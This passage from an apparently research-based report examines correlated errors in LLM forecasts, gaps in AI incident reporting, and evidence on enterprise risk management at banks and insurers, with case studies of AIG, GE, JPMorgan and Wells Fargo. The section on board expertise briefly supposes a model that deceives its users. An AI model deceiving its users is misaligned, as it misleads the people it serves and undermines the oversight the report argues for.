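Later studies of forecasting also found strongly correlated errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), several copies of one model answered 50 yes-or-no questions about future events. The average correlation between two copies' errors was about 0.68. Averaging the forecasts of *n* forecasters whose errors have correlation *ρ* reduces error as much as averaging those of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. Ten regulators who all consulted the same model would likewise get little more independent advice than one regulator would.

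*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from different companies and found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. This is higher than the figure for copies of one model, but the two studies measured errors differently. This paper defined an error as the gap between the forecast probability and what happened. By this measure, two forecasters who always give probabilities near 50% will have almost identical errors even if they have never shared any data, because both are scored against the same outcomes. Some answers had probably also leaked into the models' training data. The result suggests that using models from different developers may do little to make their errors independent, but it is weak evidence of how much it helps.

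### Why each buyer may choose the same model

Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many organisations rely on the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan set out the theory in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than less accurate, independent judgements would.

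A change that makes each lender more accurate can still leave more reliable borrowers unable to get a loan anywhere. In an invented example, three lenders use their own methods, and each wrongly refuses 10% of reliable borrowers. Their mistakes are independent, so a reliable borrower who applies to all three has a 0.1% chance of being refused by all of them. The lenders then switch to a single better model, which wrongly refuses only 8%. Each lender now makes fewer mistakes, but all three refuse the same 8% of reliable borrowers, so 80 times as many as before can't get a loan. A financial regulator that checked only each lender's error rate would miss this increase.

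Kim and colleagues looked for this effect in a simulated job market. Twenty language models rated 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions, and each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview from any firm. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable, so not every exclusion was a mistake. If every firm had used the same model for the same job description, three quarters of applicants would have got no interview.

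The harm shrinks when firms keep making offers until they fill their posts. Peng and Garg predicted in 2024 that applicants could then benefit on average from a shared model, because those it ranks highly can choose among several offers. Kim and colleagues' simulation supported this prediction, since applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all the firms used one model. But applicants whom the model undervalued had fewer independent chances elsewhere.

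The firms hired the best applicants when they used the latest models from different companies. These models were more accurate than a random selection, though their mistakes were more alike. A rule that forced a hospital to use a worse model for the sake of variety could therefore do more harm than good. It would make more sense to keep some checks that don't depend on any model, such as a second doctor's reading or a loan officer who can overrule a refusal.

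### Incidents too small to report

Most AI problems are much smaller than the failures in these examples, and current reporting rules do little to combine reports of them. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases. One criterion groups incidents that share a cause, so that officials can judge them together even if each is minor.

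That criterion determined whether a case involving Grok, xAI's chatbot, was severe enough to trigger a response. At the peak, users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Each image scored 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, below the 4 that triggers a response, but together they scored 4 or 5. Gomez and colleagues both wrote the criteria and judged the cases, and they accept that other people might have scored some cases differently.

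The gap that Gomez and colleagues found in Californian and EU reporting rules exists because both sets of rules assess incidents one at a time. California's SB 53, for example, sets thresholds for a single incident, such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that New York has adopted California's definition of a "critical safety incident", so the gap now exists there too.

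Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a European Union law, a financial firm must group related computer incidents that have the same root cause and judge their combined effect. A lender would therefore have to assess a series of small failures in one AI system together. But the duty applies to each firm separately, so DORA would not require anyone to connect the lender's failures with a hospital's.

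Schwab and colleagues surveyed 20 jurisdictions and found that every reporting duty requires one organisation to report on what it controls, and that no law creates a body to maintain an overall picture. Reports can reach the same office, as serious incident reports from EU countries reach the Commission, without anyone there being required to look for connections between them.

By adding up complaints across sectors, such a body could detect a problem that each regulator alone might miss. Suppose each of ten sectors normally receives 100 complaints about AI a month, with a standard deviation of 10, and a bad update adds ten complaints in each. A regulator who sees 110 has little reason for concern, because chance alone would produce at least that many about one month in six. Across all ten sectors, the extra complaints raise the total from 1,000 to 1,100. If the random variation in each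 sector is independent, it partly cancels in the total, so the combined standard deviation is only about 32 and chance would produce such a rise roughly one month in a thousand.

This advantage shrinks if complaints in different sectors rise and fall together for other reasons, such as a television programme about AI. At a correlation of 0.5, the combined standard deviation is 74, and the same rise would occur by chance in about one month in eleven. The body would do better to compare products that had received the update with those that had not, but it would need to know which version each product used.

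Gomez and colleagues recommend similar monitoring for harms with no clear beginning or end, which they call standing conditions. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of mental health conditions such as psychosis or mania. Regulators would be responding constantly if they treated every such case as an emergency, but a rule triggered only by a single large event would never apply. Banks watch for fraud losses above an expected level, and an AI regulator could likewise respond to a sudden or sustained increase in cases.

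Adding up risks across sectors would require developers to use the same definitions and report continuously. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published figures on harm to users, but they measure different things, so the figures can't be added together. Developers also see most of the warning signs but have the least reason to report them.

Combining different kinds of harm is harder than counting complaints. The Grok images and the psychological harm to chatbot users each scored 3 in several categories, but neither reached 4 in any category under the scale's strict definitions, and the scale had no rule for combining categories. Gomez and colleagues also warn that systems built on thresholds tend to give more weight to harms that are easy to measure, such as deaths and damaged property. A central body could publish separate totals for each kind of harm, which would let it notice a common cause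 without first deciding how to weigh humiliating images against injuries.

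## Whether companies with a central risk function fare better

A central risk function can be useful even if it is poor at adding up risks, because it can stop a trader or a product team from taking risks that endanger the whole company. Researchers have looked for this benefit by comparing companies with strong and weak central risk functions. Many studied insurers and banks, which publish detailed accounts and adopted enterprise risk management (ERM) early.

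### Insurers and their market value

*The Value of Enterprise Risk Management* (Hoyt and Liebenberg, 2011) found that US insurers with ERM were worth roughly 20% more than those without it. Like McShane and colleagues, Hoyt and Liebenberg measured value by Tobin's Q, the ratio of market value to book value.

An effect of that size is hard to attribute to risk management alone. Suppose an insurer has assets of 100, liabilities of 85 and shares worth 15, so its Q is (15 + 85)/100, or 1. To raise Q to 1.2, adopting ERM would have to more than double the value of the shares, from 15 to 35.

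Some of the premium probably reflects the kind of insurer that adopts ERM. In their 2010 version, Hoyt and Liebenberg found that adopters tended to be larger, with less debt and more shares held by institutions such as pension funds. They allowed for such differences by estimating the decision to adopt ERM and its effect on value together, which works only if the model includes the reasons insurers adopt ERM.

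Hoyt and Liebenberg treated the appointment of a chief risk officer as the sign that a company had adopted enterprise risk management (ERM). As Beasley, Pagach and Warr point out, an appointment doesn't show how fully a company has put ERM into practice. Their 2008 study examined how share prices reacted to such appointments. Outside finance, the reaction was better at large companies with unstable earnings and worse at companies with a lot of cash. They did not find this pattern at financial companies.

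McShane and colleagues used a more detailed measure, the five-level grades that the credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) had begun to give insurers for their risk management. S&P based the grades on each insurer's culture, controls, models and preparation for new risks. The researchers treated the lower three levels as traditional risk management, in which each department handles its own risks, and the upper two as ERM. They compared 82 listed insurers using ratings from April 2008. The table shows how Q at the other levels differed from Q at the middle level, after allowing for size, debt, profitability and other features.

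| S&P rating | Insurers | Difference in Tobin's Q |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 6 | 0.14 lower |
| Adequate | 45 | 0.09 lower |
| Adequate with a positive trend | 12 | (baseline) |
| Strong | 14 | None |
| Excellent | 5 | 0.06 lower, possibly by chance |

Insurers that controlled each risk well were worth more than those that didn't, but insurers that also managed their risks together were worth no more than those that only controlled each one well. S&P had expected the top two groups to lose less in extremely bad times, and 2008 was such a year.

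With only 19 insurers in the top two groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The rating may also have raised an insurer's value directly, because it counts towards the insurer's overall credit rating, and customers pay more for a policy from an insurer with a good credit rating. Even the gain at the lower levels may therefore be partly due to S&P's approval.

Bohnert, Gatzert and colleagues (2018) also used S&P's ratings and found that Tobin's Q was about 6.5% higher at European insurers with high-quality risk management. This result is more favourable than the one McShane and colleagues got, but the two need not conflict, because comparing two broad groups can't separate the benefit of good controls in each department from the benefit of managing all the risks together.

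*The Valuation Implications of Enterprise Risk Management Maturity* reports a 25% valuation premium for companies with mature ERM between 2006 and 2011, larger than the premium Hoyt and Liebenberg found. Companies rated themselves on a five-point scale run by the Risk and Insurance Management Society, so a company with confident management could both rate itself highly and be valued highly by the stock market. The parts of the score most closely linked to value measured senior executives' engagement in ERM.

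Grace and colleagues, in *The Value of Investing in Enterprise Risk Management*, asked which parts of ERM were worth paying for. Insurers performed better if they had a dedicated risk manager and a model of how much capital they needed to survive extreme losses. The best combination included a fairly simple model and, as the risk manager, a committee of people from different functions that reported to the board or the chief executive. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing who should make up the central risk function, and its result favours a central body made up partly of people from the rest of the company.

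### Seventy-two American banks

Market value is a roundabout way to judge a risk function, whose main job is to prevent very large losses. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) measured those losses more directly in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, a study of 72 listed US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks). Together, these companies held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

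From the banks' public filings for 1994 to 2009, they built a risk management index with six parts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer, or an equivalent, responsible for the whole company;
- whether that officer was an executive officer of the company;
- whether the officer was among its five highest-paid executives;
- the officer's pay, without shares and options, as a proportion of the chief executive's total pay;
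- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average across the banks.

Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six measures into one score using principal component analysis, a statistical method that weights them to capture as much of the difference between banks as possible. Some of the pay figures are guesses, because companies have to publish pay only for their five best-paid executives. If the risk officer was not among them, the researchers assumed that the officer earned slightly less than the fifth.

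Only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, so by then the index was measuring the officer's standing and the board's attention. Across the period, the officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of cases.

Ellul and Yerramilli used share prices to measure tail risk, the risk of rare but very large losses. For each bank and year, they averaged the falls in the share price over the worst 5% of trading days, about 13 days. The average fall was typically 4.7%. They then asked how tail risk differed when a bank's index score was one standard deviation higher, after allowing for features such as its size, profits and bad loans.

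| Comparison | Difference in tail risk |
|---|---|
| Between banks, 1995–2010 | 5.4% lower |
| Between banks in the crisis years, 2007 and 2008 | 10.6% lower |
| Within the same bank over time, 1995–2010 | 13.2% lower |

These differences are useful but modest. A 5.4% reduction means that the shares fell an average of about 4.4% on the worst days instead of 4.7%.

For the crisis years, Ellul and Yerramilli used each bank's average score from 2005 and 2006, before the crisis. Banks with higher scores later had fewer bad loans and better share returns. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a return on assets about half a percentage point higher. That difference was 89% of the average return on assets for those years, but only because the average was so low, and Ellul and Yerramilli warn against applying the crisis figures to normal times. Over the longer period, the link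 with profits was about twice as strong in the crisis years as in other years, and shares in high-scoring banks did better only during the crisis. Both findings are what one would expect if a strong risk function works like insurance.

It is less clear what the risk officers prevented. High-scoring banks at first appeared to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the heart of the crisis, but the difference largely disappeared once the analysis controlled more fully for bank size. The index also had almost no correlation with tail risk before any adjustments. Large banks tended to have both stronger risk functions and more tail risk, so the result depends on correctly separating the effect of size from the effect of the risk function.

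A high score did not guarantee good conduct either. Wells Fargo had the highest score before the crisis, but its staff later turned out to have opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for.

### Cause or culture

A cautious bank might take fewer risks and also hire a powerful risk officer, who would then get credit for caution that was already there. Or a bank that planned to take large risks might appoint a strong officer to control them, which would make the officer look less useful than they were. Ellul and Yerramilli tried several ways to separate these explanations from a real effect.

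The 13.2% figure comes from comparing each bank with itself in other years. A culture that stayed the same cannot explain why a bank's tail risk was lower after its score rose. But a change in culture could explain the drop, for instance if a new chief executive cut risks and promoted the risk officer in the same year.

Ellul and Yerramilli also looked at what banks did after Russia's financial crisis of 1998. Banks with high tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk functions in the years that followed and improved them no faster than other banks. If banks matched their controls to their risks, those hit hardest should have strengthened their risk functions the most. The finding suggests instead that a bank's risk culture changes slowly and shapes both its risks and its controls, which is a reason not to read simple comparisons between banks as cause and effect.

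The most ambitious test used the behaviour of other banks. Between 1998 and 2000, many banks strengthened their risk functions, partly because of the Russian crisis and partly because a 1999 law let them enter new kinds of business. Ellul and Yerramilli calculated how much other banks of similar size had raised their scores, used this to predict each bank's own later score, and checked whether the predicted part was associated with lower tail risk. It was, though with much less statistical certainty. The test assumes that the changes at similar banks affected a bank's tail risk only through its own risk function. This is plausible but not certain, because banks of the same size also faced similar competition and were entering similar businesses.

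The link remained in a further test that allowed for each bank's tail risk in the two previous years. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that changes in banks' appetite for risk cannot explain the whole result. They think that culture and a real effect both contribute, but that the two are very difficult to separate.

Their *Internet Appendix for “Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk”* (2012) repeats the analysis with two slightly different versions of the index. One keeps the weights fixed over the whole period, and the other adds whether the managers' main risk committee reports directly to the board. With either version, the effect within the same bank was about half as large and no longer statistically significant. The differences between banks remained, as they did when the sample included ten investment firms such as Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns.

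The appendix also separates the risk officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight. During the crisis, higher profits were associated mainly with a relatively well-paid risk officer, while fewer bad loans and better share returns were associated mainly with an experienced and active risk committee. Neither measure alone reproduced all the results found with the full index.

### Banks that had no choice

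The Dodd-Frank Act, the American law that followed the financial crisis, allowed a better test of whether a central risk function improves a company's results. It led to rules that required a risk committee at listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets and a chief risk officer at those with at least $50 billion. Some banks already had these, so they could be compared with banks that had to add them.

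In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) compared 14 banks that had to create a risk committee with 38 that already had one, before and after the change. If risk committees reduced risk, it should have fallen further at the 14 banks. Risk, measured mainly by daily swings in share prices, fell in both groups, but no further at the banks forced to change. They also found no clear difference between banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold.

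Balasubramanyan and colleagues found that share prices at banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer became about 23% more volatile relative to those at banks that already had one. This is weak evidence that the officers increased volatility, because only four banks had to appoint one. The 19 banks that already had an officer had also been more volatile during the crisis, so their volatility had more room to fall afterwards. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009.

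The result still weakens the simple claim that a central risk function makes a company safer. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that some banks may have treated the rules as a nuisance and given the new officer no power. Others may have monitored risk more closely and then felt able to take more of it.

Earlier research is mixed. Hines and Peters (2015) concluded that risk committees that financial firms set up voluntarily were largely symbolic. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found that banks made more use of risky derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer. They explain this by moral licensing, in which people who feel they have acted responsibly then allow themselves more freedom. But Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that bank shares did better in the financial crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board, while having a risk committee made no difference.

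The two main bank studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Ellul and Yerramilli's index measured how much standing the risk function had, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether a bank had the legally required officer or committee at all. A bank whose risk officer had little seniority or pay, and whose board rarely discussed risk, could meet the legal requirement and still score badly on the index. Board practices also seem to matter. *Risk governance*, another study of US bank holding companies, found that companies performed significantly better when their boards adopted practices for deciding how much risk to accept.

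There is reasonable evidence that a risk function needs authority, and fairly good evidence that creating a risk officer's post is not enough. To settle the matter, a test would have to give some banks' risk officers real power for reasons unrelated to the banks' own attitude to risk, and nobody has run one.

### Directors who know the business

Ellul and Yerramilli's index mainly measures rank, pay and attention. Only one of its six parts concerns knowledge, and a bank could satisfy that part with a single director who had once worked in finance. The index doesn't show whether the chief risk officer understood mortgages, derivatives or any other part of the bank. A powerful officer who knew little about a unit would score higher than an expert with less pay and a lower rank.

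Ellul and Yerramilli also found that risk functions tended to be weaker at banks where more of the independent directors had worked in finance. When that share rose by ten percentage points, a bank's index score fell by roughly 0.4 of a standard deviation, even though financial experience on the risk committee counts toward the score.

They explain this as substitution, meaning that banks build strong internal controls when their directors lack the expertise to watch risks themselves. This is plausible because an experienced director may spot a dangerous position without help, though a few directors who meet several times a year can't follow thousands of trades. Alternatively, former bankers may be more comfortable with the risks that bankers usually take, or see less need for someone to challenge them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

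If boards do treat expertise as a substitute for independent oversight, an AI developer with distinguished engineers on its board might give its risk staff less power than a developer whose directors do not understand the technology. That would be a mistake if expertise and independent oversight protect against different failures. For example, an expert can explain why a model might deceive its users, but someone still needs the authority to delay a profitable release.

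### One design for every company

In a 2009 study of 112 US companies that had disclosed their enterprise risk management (ERM) activities, Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and Chih-Yang Tseng argued that the benefit of ERM depends on how well it suits the company. They considered five features: the uncertainty of the company's surroundings, the competition in its industry, its size, its complexity and how closely its board monitored management. Companies did better when their ERM matched these features. However, the researchers based their definition of a good match on the companies in the same sample that had performed well, so they were almost certain to find some support for their theory.

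Anette Mikes and Robert Kaplan reached a similar view from years of interviews with risk officers and studies of individual companies. They argue in *When One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2015) that the right design depends partly on the kind of risk. A company can use rules and audits to prevent fraud or careless mistakes. Rules and audits help much less with risks it takes deliberately, such as launching a new product, or with outside events it can't control.

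In an earlier article, *Managing Risks* (2012), Mikes and Kaplan described three ways of using risk staff:

- At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds space probes, independent technical experts challenged the engineers' designs.
- At Hydro One, a Canadian electricity company, a small central team ran workshops where employees from all levels identified and ranked the risks.
- At JPMorgan's private bank, risk managers worked alongside the people who managed clients' money and questioned their decisions as markets moved.

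The Jet Propulsion Laboratory needed deep knowledge of a few large projects, Hydro One needed to gather knowledge from many people, and the private bank needed quick answers. Each arrangement has its own weakness. For example, risk managers who work alongside the people they monitor may start to think like them.

The argument that a risk function's design should fit the company is sensible but hard to disprove, because whenever a central function fails, a supporter can say that the design didn't suit the company. The argument is useful only when someone says in advance which design suits which risks, as Mikes and Kaplan partly do. On their account, a developer might reasonably use central experts to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks, but place risk staff inside the team that builds a medical product.

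### Paperwork that looks like control

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, is more critical. In *The Risk Management of Nothing* (2009), written after the financial crisis, he argues that enterprise risk management developed around what auditors can check. A company can have its risk registers, approval records and statements of how much risk it will accept in perfect order and still miss how its risks connect with those of other firms. At worst, the paperwork gives managers a false sense of security.

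Balasubramanyan and colleagues found that banks used the word "risk" in their filings an average of 170 times in 2005 and 322 times in 2015, but the banks that had to create risk committees became no safer than the others as a result. *A Systematic Literature Review of Enterprise Risk Management* (2026) notes that some firms adopt ERM as a "box-ticking exercise", while others build it into their planning. This difference makes the effects of ERM difficult to compare.

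Defenders of ERM can reply that paperwork alone would not explain lower tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk using share prices on each bank's worst days, and a risk register is unlikely to stop investors from selling in a crisis. They also cite Keys and colleagues (2009), who found fewer defaults on mortgages from lenders that paid their risk managers a larger share of top executives' pay. Records can also improve judgement if someone has to answer for them, as the Chinese bank in Qian and colleagues' study found when it made loan officers sign their ratings.

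These replies hold for risk managers who have authority, but not for every version of ERM. Power's criticism is strongest against companies that can show an inspector a complete process but can't name a decision that the process changed. A regulator could ask an AI developer for decisions like that, such as the last three releases that its risk staff delayed and what happened next. A developer might have no examples because it had no dangerous releases, so a lack of them would be a reason to look further but wouldn't prove that its risk management had failed.

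### Research since 2020

Newer studies cover more countries and industries. *From Risk to Value* reviews 79 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and finds that attention has shifted since 2016 from rich countries to developing ones. Only 29 of the studies concern financial institutions alone. *Mapping the influence of enterprise risk management*, by Zheng and colleagues, analyses 135 documents, including 27 articles in leading journals. It concludes that ERM generally improves performance, especially once it is well established, although results are mixed in some settings.

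A count of positive studies can exaggerate the benefit. Journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect, and reviewing more studies won't remove a weakness most of them share, which is that companies choose whether to adopt enterprise risk management. Well-run companies may be more likely to adopt it and to keep it long enough for it to mature.

Gao, Hsu and Liu (2025), in *Enterprise Risk Management, Financial Reporting and Firm Operations*, searched the financial reports of 648 companies from 2004 to 2014 for signs of ERM. Companies with ERM published more reliable accounts, and their later cash flows and share returns were steadier. Steadier results are closer to the purpose of risk management than a higher market value is. But the study depends on what companies disclosed, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a company could practise ERM without mentioning it.

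The recent work makes it more likely that enterprise risk management (ERM) is associated with good performance, and not only among American insurers. It provides much less evidence on whether ERM causes that performance. The Dodd-Frank study, despite its small sample, is still more informative about causation than the reviews.

### From banks to AI developers

The lessons apply most directly to boards. The White House accord already calls for an independent board committee and an internal team to check controls. The Dodd-Frank evidence suggests that little will change if developers only create these bodies. It would be more useful to know how often the committee meets, whether the head of risk reports to it directly, and whether that person is senior enough to delay a release. Questions like these could adapt much of the index to AI developers.

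Banks and AI developers also need an independent risk function for similar reasons. Ellul and Yerramilli start from the problem that bank traders earn bonuses from gambles that pay off in most years but occasionally ruin the bank. A product team at an AI developer may gain from a model that users enjoy, while the harm appears later and elsewhere. In both cases, someone who doesn't share the reward should be able to block the decision.

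The reasoning is weaker for public regulators. A health regulator doesn't earn a bonus when a hospital buys an AI product, so it has less need for a central body to restrain it than a trading desk has for a chief risk officer. The regulator may become too close to the companies it oversees or ignore harm in other sectors, but the enterprise risk management studies didn't examine either problem.

Much of the harm from AI would also not show up in share prices. A bank's tail risk is the risk of large losses to its own shareholders. If an AI tutor leaves thousands of pupils with false beliefs, its developer's shares may never fall. A central risk function could therefore protect the developer well but do little for the pupils, unless the law made the developer pay for the harm or the board decided to count it among the company's risks.

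None of these studies tested whether central staff judge risks better than specialists do. They compared companies by their use of ERM, the rank of their central risk function and the attention it got from the board, but didn't record who had the final say on a given loan, policy or product. A strong risk officer might have worked by overruling the specialists or by getting executives to listen to them. The index would have been the same in either case, although the two cases lead to very different designs for an AI regulator.

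A better test would compare companies whose risk functions have equal authority. In some, central staff would decide whether each use of a model was safe. In others, specialists in the business units would decide, and central staff could intervene only if a problem affected several units. Large banks and hospital groups that use one model for many purposes could provide this comparison if they recorded who made each decision and any harm that followed.

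## What failures at diversified companies show

Companies rarely reveal who made a risky decision and who objected to it, except after a disaster, when official inquiries and internal investigations publish emails, minutes and risk reports. At five companies with very different business units, these records show how a risk in one unit got past the people who were supposed to watch it.

### AIG's savings bank supervisor

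American International Group (AIG) was mainly an insurer, and state regulators supervised its American insurance companies. Its Financial Products unit, run largely from London, sold credit default swaps, which compensate the buyer if a loan or bond isn't repaid. Many covered bundles of American mortgages. The swaps resembled insurance, but deregulation had barred state regulators from overseeing them, according to Insurance Journal's (2011) summary of findings by the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

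The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency that specialised in savings banks, supervised the AIG group as a whole. It became AIG's supervisor in 2000 because AIG had bought a savings bank. In testimony, the OTS (2010) put that bank's assets at $1.1 billion. The whole group had about $1 trillion before the crisis.

Many of the swaps required AIG to hand over cash as security if the mortgage bundles lost market value or if AIG's own credit rating fell. AIG could therefore run out of money even if every mortgage bundle eventually paid in full. The unit's lawyer had reviewed these terms and considered them standard. But AIG's most senior executives, including its chief risk officer, told the commission that they learned of the terms only in 2007, when banks began to demand cash. An accountant AIG had hired to improve the unit's accounts resigned that autumn, and later told Congress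 that the unit's head had kept him out of valuing the swaps for fear he would "pollute the process".

By August 2008 the danger was visible from outside AIG. The New York Fed had listed six concerns, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, including the demands for cash, the effect of a further downgrade and AIG's limited emergency credit. The downgrade came in mid-September, and AIG couldn't meet the demands for cash. The rescue grew to about $180 billion, according to Life Insurance International.

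The OTS argued that its oversight of the unit was limited because nobody regulated the credit derivatives market, according to *US regulation*, an article on Risk.net. The lack of regulation explains why the swaps escaped ordinary rules, but not why the group's supervisor failed to ask what a downgrade would do to AIG's cash. Scott Polakoff, a senior OTS official, admitted that the office had not fully assessed this. Consumer Watchdog quotes him as saying that the OTS should have taken "an entirely different approach" in 2004. The unit stopped selling the swaps in 2005 but kept those it had already sold. Congress later abolished the OTS.

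Specialist regulators might not have saved AIG, because they had trouble even in their own field. State regulators supervised AIG's life insurers, which lent out some of their investments in return for cash and put much of the cash into mortgage securities that then lost value. The insurers' losses and the losses on AIG's swaps both came from American mortgages, and a regulator who saw only one of the two businesses would have missed how much the group depended on those mortgages.

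### Old care policies at General Electric

General Electric (GE) made jet engines, power turbines and medical scanners. It had left most of its insurance business by 2006 but kept many old long-term care policies, which pay for nursing homes or help at home. It mostly held them as a reinsurer, covering claims on policies other insurers had sold.

People often claim on such policies decades after buying them, so the insurer's accounts depend on forecasts. Suppose an insurer expects 5% of customers to cancel each year, but only 1% do. After 20 years it will still cover 82% of them instead of the expected 36%, and many will be old enough to need care. An engineer on GE's board could follow that arithmetic but would have little idea whether 5% was a sensible forecast. The actuaries at GE's main care insurer and the regulator in Kansas, where it was based, were much better placed to judge.

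From 2015 to 2017 GE lowered its forecasts of future insurance claims without telling shareholders how uncertain those forecasts were, according to BloombergQuint's *GE Fined $200 Million in SEC Probe of Power, Insurance Units*. OCCRP's *U.S. SEC Fines General Electric for Misleading Investors* reports that actual claims were rising at the time. In January 2018 GE announced a $6.2 billion charge for the policies. It also said it would have to set aside $15 billion, according to Claims Journal (2020).

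Pressure from the top for good earnings may have caused GE's insurance problems, although the more obvious explanation is that an industrial company didn't understand insurance. The SEC's *General Electric Agrees to Pay $200 Million Penalty for Disclosure Violations* (2020) provides some evidence against that explanation. GE's power division, which was much closer to the company's main expertise, had also been cutting its cost estimates. Those cuts produced a quarter of the division's profits in 2016 and nearly half in the first nine months of 2017, and GE didn't explain this to investors. Two units with quite different specialists had therefore both reported better results by lowering their forecasts of costs.

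GE's shares fell almost 75% in 2017 and 2018 as the problems in both businesses became public. GE paid the $200 million without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to report to the SEC for a year on its accounting and disclosure controls. It stressed that the SEC had not alleged any misstatement in the company's earlier accounts (ThinkAdvisor, *GE Puts SEC Long-Term Care Insurance Probe Behind It*, 2020). The SEC's case concerned what GE told investors, so it does not establish whether GE's leaders misread the insurance forecasts or understood the danger and kept quiet.

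### JPMorgan's new risk model

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Traders in its London branch held a portfolio of credit derivatives meant partly to protect the bank in a downturn. In the first three months of 2012, they roughly tripled the portfolio to about $157 billion. Rivals nicknamed one of the traders the London Whale. The office had its own risk managers and a risk committee that met rarely, usually with nobody from the rest of the bank present.

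In mid-January the portfolio pushed both the office and the whole bank over their limits for value at risk. JPMorgan's leaders temporarily raised the bank's limit, expecting a new model from the office to lower value at risk soon. At the end of the month, the new model cut the office's value at risk from $132 million to $66 million, though the traders hadn't reduced their positions.

Staff ran the new model by copying figures between spreadsheets, and one formula was wrong. It divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of by their average, so the model recorded a rise from 4 to 6 as 20% instead of 40%. A central group had reviewed and approved the model.

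Other measures still showed the danger. A Senate inquiry counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits between January and April. One measure suggested that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A risk manager in the office dismissed that figure as "garbage", but the bank eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

In April Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, relied on what the office had told him and publicly called the affair a "tempest in a teapot". JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) concluded that the office's judgement, execution and escalation had been poor, and that scrutiny had not kept up with the portfolio. JPMorgan went back to the old model, replaced the office's managers and recovered some of their pay. It also paid regulators about $920 million.

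The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that New York Fed staff had identified risks in the office's trading in 2008 and 2010 but had not carried out the examinations they planned (Federal Reserve OIG, 2014).

### Dismissals at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo's managers liked to tell each business to "run it like you own it". Each business had its own risk and personnel staff, who answered mainly to its head. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) found that managers had regarded this structure as a better way to handle risk, and credited it with bringing the bank through the 2008 crisis in fairly good shape. Four independent directors led the inquiry, for which lawyers held 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents.

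The Community Bank, which ran the branches, set sales targets that its leaders expected only half the regions to meet. Some employees met them by opening accounts without customers' permission. The signs were spread around the company, and nobody was responsible for putting them together. Personnel staff recorded dismissals, lawyers dealt with individual claims, and auditors checked procedures and mostly found them effective. The share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum also fell, from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012.

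Some people at the centre knew about part of the problem. The chief operational risk officer knew that the Community Bank lost about 1,000 employees a year over improper sales, but thought this was a low number for such a large business. Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer, asked in October 2012 whether the targets were producing sales that didn't serve customers, but he had no power to order a change. When a regional manager raised the problem with Loughlin, the manager was told not to speak to him again by Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the Community Bank.

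After the *Los Angeles Times* reported on the sales pressure in 2013, the board heard that sales practices were a "high" risk. A year later Loughlin's staff lowered the rating to "medium", largely because the Community Bank seemed to be improving. In May 2015 the board's risk committee asked how many people had lost their jobs over improper sales. Internal investigators had counted 1,229 in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014, but the committee came away with a figure of 230, which came from one narrower investigation. Directors did not learn that the total since 2011 was about 5,300 until the bank settled with regulators in September 2016.

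Wells Fargo paid $185 million in that settlement and another $3 billion in 2020. Its chief executive resigned, and the board took back or withheld more than $180 million in pay from senior managers. The directors concluded that a strong central risk function works best for such a bank. The bank moved 4,100 risk employees from its businesses to the central function in 2016 and planned to move another 1,100 the next year.

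The bank's figures only partly support that remedy. The share of new accounts with money in them began to rise in 2013 and passed 95% by 2016, so most of the recovery came before the risk staff moved. Growth in the sales targets had slowed in 2013, and both the Community Bank and the central staff were paying more attention. Better incentives and closer scrutiny may have helped more than the new reporting lines, although it is hard to know whether the improvement would have lasted without them.

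### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Unlike Wells Fargo, Credit Suisse had both a risk team inside the business that served hedge funds and a second team, credit risk management, that was independent of that business. Both teams followed Archegos, a client that invested Bill Hwang's fortune. Archegos used swaps to take on the gains and losses on shares without owning them. In return, it paid Credit Suisse a deposit, known as margin, to protect the bank if Archegos couldn't cover its losses.

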